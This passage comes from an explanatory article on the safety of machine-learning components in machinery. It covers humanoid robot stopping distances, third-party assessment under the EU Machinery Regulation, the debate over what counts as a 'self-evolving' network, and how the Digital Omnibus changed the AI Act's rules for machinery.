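The worst-case total is about 1.1 s, and the two unrated stages take up roughly nine tenths of it. A person walking at 1.6 m/s covers nearly 1.8 m in that time, or about 2.0 m if the message takes the full 192 ms. The light curtain would have to stand at least that far from the robot, which is more than the length of the cell's shorter side, and further still if the robot could walk towards it.

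Stopping faster isn't necessarily safer, because an abrupt halt can knock the robot off balance. Stopping time also depends on where the robot is in its step, since it can halt quickly with both feet on the ground but must first put its foot down if it is mid-step. Ding and colleagues interrupted the wireless link in four ways, three times each, and the robot came to a stable standstill within 0.5 to 1.3 s every time. Twelve successes are a good sign, but they don't rule out a robot that falls in up to about 22% of such stops.

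A laser sensor on the robot can also stop it when something is in the way. Ding and colleagues left this stop out of their safety argument because they could not establish its performance level or its independence. They also mention a learned monitor that predicts whether the robot can still stop without falling. The monitor may prevent some falls, but its output is a probability estimated from data, so the safety function would again include a network that has to be graded.

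For now, a factory could keep people far enough away that a falling humanoid can't reach them. Cutting the power would then be acceptable, and the conventional calculation would work again. But a humanoid behind a fence loses much of its advantage over an ordinary robot arm.

### The EU Machinery Regulation

Under European law, where the network sits in a machine is a legal matter as well as a technical one. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, replaces the 2006 Machinery Directive from 20 January 2027. The original text gave the date as 14 January, and IBF Solutions lists the correction.

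Manufacturers can declare conformity for many machines without an outside assessor, and Annex I of the regulation lists the exceptions. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, a summary of the law, gives six categories that require third-party assessment. The fifth consists of safety components that use machine learning to perform a safety function and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". Locherer and colleagues read the sixth as extending the requirement to machines with such systems built in.

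The third party is a notified body, an organisation that a national authority has approved for the task. Manufacturers of learned safety components can't avoid using one by following standards, because these components are in Part A of the annex. According to draft minutes of the Machinery Expert Group (2026), that option exists only for products in Part B, and only if harmonised standards cover all the relevant requirements.

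Locherer and colleagues describe three ways to obtain the assessment. The notified body can examine a sample of the product, after which the manufacturer checks its own production. The notified body can also assess the manufacturer's whole quality system, or it can examine every unit, which makes sense for a single special machine. The company that makes 50 robots with the person detector would probably choose the first option. Since retraining changes the product, the company should expect to return to the notified body with each new version.

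The technical documentation has to describe the capabilities and limitations of data-driven safety controls. The person detector's developers could write that their pictures contain only 50 wheelchairs. A company that uses a foundation model could report only the limitations it found in tests, because it doesn't know what was in the pretraining data. Locherer and colleagues also mention a possible shortage of notified bodies for such components, so the company might wait a while for an assessor.

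The regulation's category covers machine learning that ensures a safety function. A VLA that only moves the arm falls outside it, as long as a separate safety layer made of conventional parts provides the protection. The machine as a whole still has to meet the regulation's safety requirements.

### Does a frozen network count as "self-evolving"?

The person detector's parameters stay fixed after training, and the regulation doesn't define "self-evolving". Locherer and colleagues say the term could mean only software that continues to learn in use, or could also include software whose behaviour evolved during training and then stopped changing. They consider it essential to resolve this because it determines a product's category.

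The testing company Intertek (2025) favors the wider reading. It argues that the unpredictability the law addresses comes from training, whether or not the training continues, and it expressly includes pretrained networks and models frozen after reinforcement learning. Intertek's article is not an official interpretation, and the company benefits from the wider reading because it sells assessments of this kind.

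The wording supports the narrow reading, because a network that gives the same score for the same picture every day isn't evolving in any ordinary sense. Under the wide reading, oddly, an engineer who worked out the speed rule v = 0.5d − 0.4 by hand might need no notified body, but one who used a training program to find the same two numbers would.

The purpose of the rule favours the wide reading of "self-evolving", since legislators seem unlikely to have created a category for products that careful manufacturers don't make. TR 5469 permits learning in operation only where the AI has no effect on the safety function. If "self-evolving" meant only continued learning, the category would cover almost no products from manufacturers who follow that guidance, and the trained networks they do use for safety would be exempt from compulsory assessment.

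Official guidance may settle the matter. The European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery's *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs) related to Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2026) includes a sheet on these two categories, number 00.513. The European Commission is also preparing a guide to the regulation, which IBF Solutions expected in the fourth quarter of 2026. A manufacturer with a frozen network in a safety function would be wise to plan for assessment by a notified body, because selling a machine without a compulsory assessment is unlawful, while preparing for one that proves unnecessary costs money.

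### What remains of the AI Act for machinery

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, including on risk management, data quality and technical documentation. Until July 2026, a learned safety component for a machine was due to come under both laws, and Locherer and colleagues still describe a procedure that assesses it under each.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed this by moving machinery to a different section of the AI Act's Annex I, so most of the high-risk rules no longer apply to it directly. Instead, the Commission must add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation through a delegated act, a legal text it adopts under powers from Parliament and the member states. These requirements must apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP, a French occupational-risk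 body, concludes that in principle a manufacturer will not need a separate assessment under the AI Act.

The new law also changed the definition of a safety component. A component now counts if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure endangers them. The recitals exclude systems that serve only purposes such as convenience, automation or better performance. The person detector is clearly a safety component. A VLA that drives the arm has no protective purpose, but its failure could endanger people if nothing else stopped the arm, so whether it counts as a safety component may also depend on the independence of the safety layer. Even if NVIDIA's forklift system were sold as a way to load trailers faster, it would meet the second part of the definition, because a worker is in danger if the cameras fail to detect them.

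Locherer and colleagues explain that a system used as a safety component is high-risk only if the law for that type of product also requires a third-party assessment. If a frozen network doesn't count as "self-evolving", its manufacturer avoids assessment by a notified body, and so probably the new requirements of 2028 as well.

In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, Ståhl and Romani (2026) object that the change leaves workers facing uncertainty until August 2028. They imagine a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a colleague stepping out from behind a stack of boxes, so the emergency brake does not engage. They also warn that narrowing the definition further could remove systems like this brake from the high-risk category.

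The limbo is only partial, because from January 2027 a notified body has to assess such a brake, at least on the wide reading of "self-evolving". The delay also affects other regulated products, whose high-risk AI rules the same law postponed to 2 August 2028. Machinery differs because its AI requirements don't exist yet, and the AI Act's own rules will not fill the gap if the Commission is late.

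In the meantime, manufacturers may use harmonised standards written for the AI Act to show that they meet the Machinery Regulation's requirements for high-risk AI. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only one harmonised standard, on quality management, and the others were still in development. A quality management standard can require a company to keep good records of how it trained a network, but it can't give a notified body a limit on how many people the network may fail to detect.
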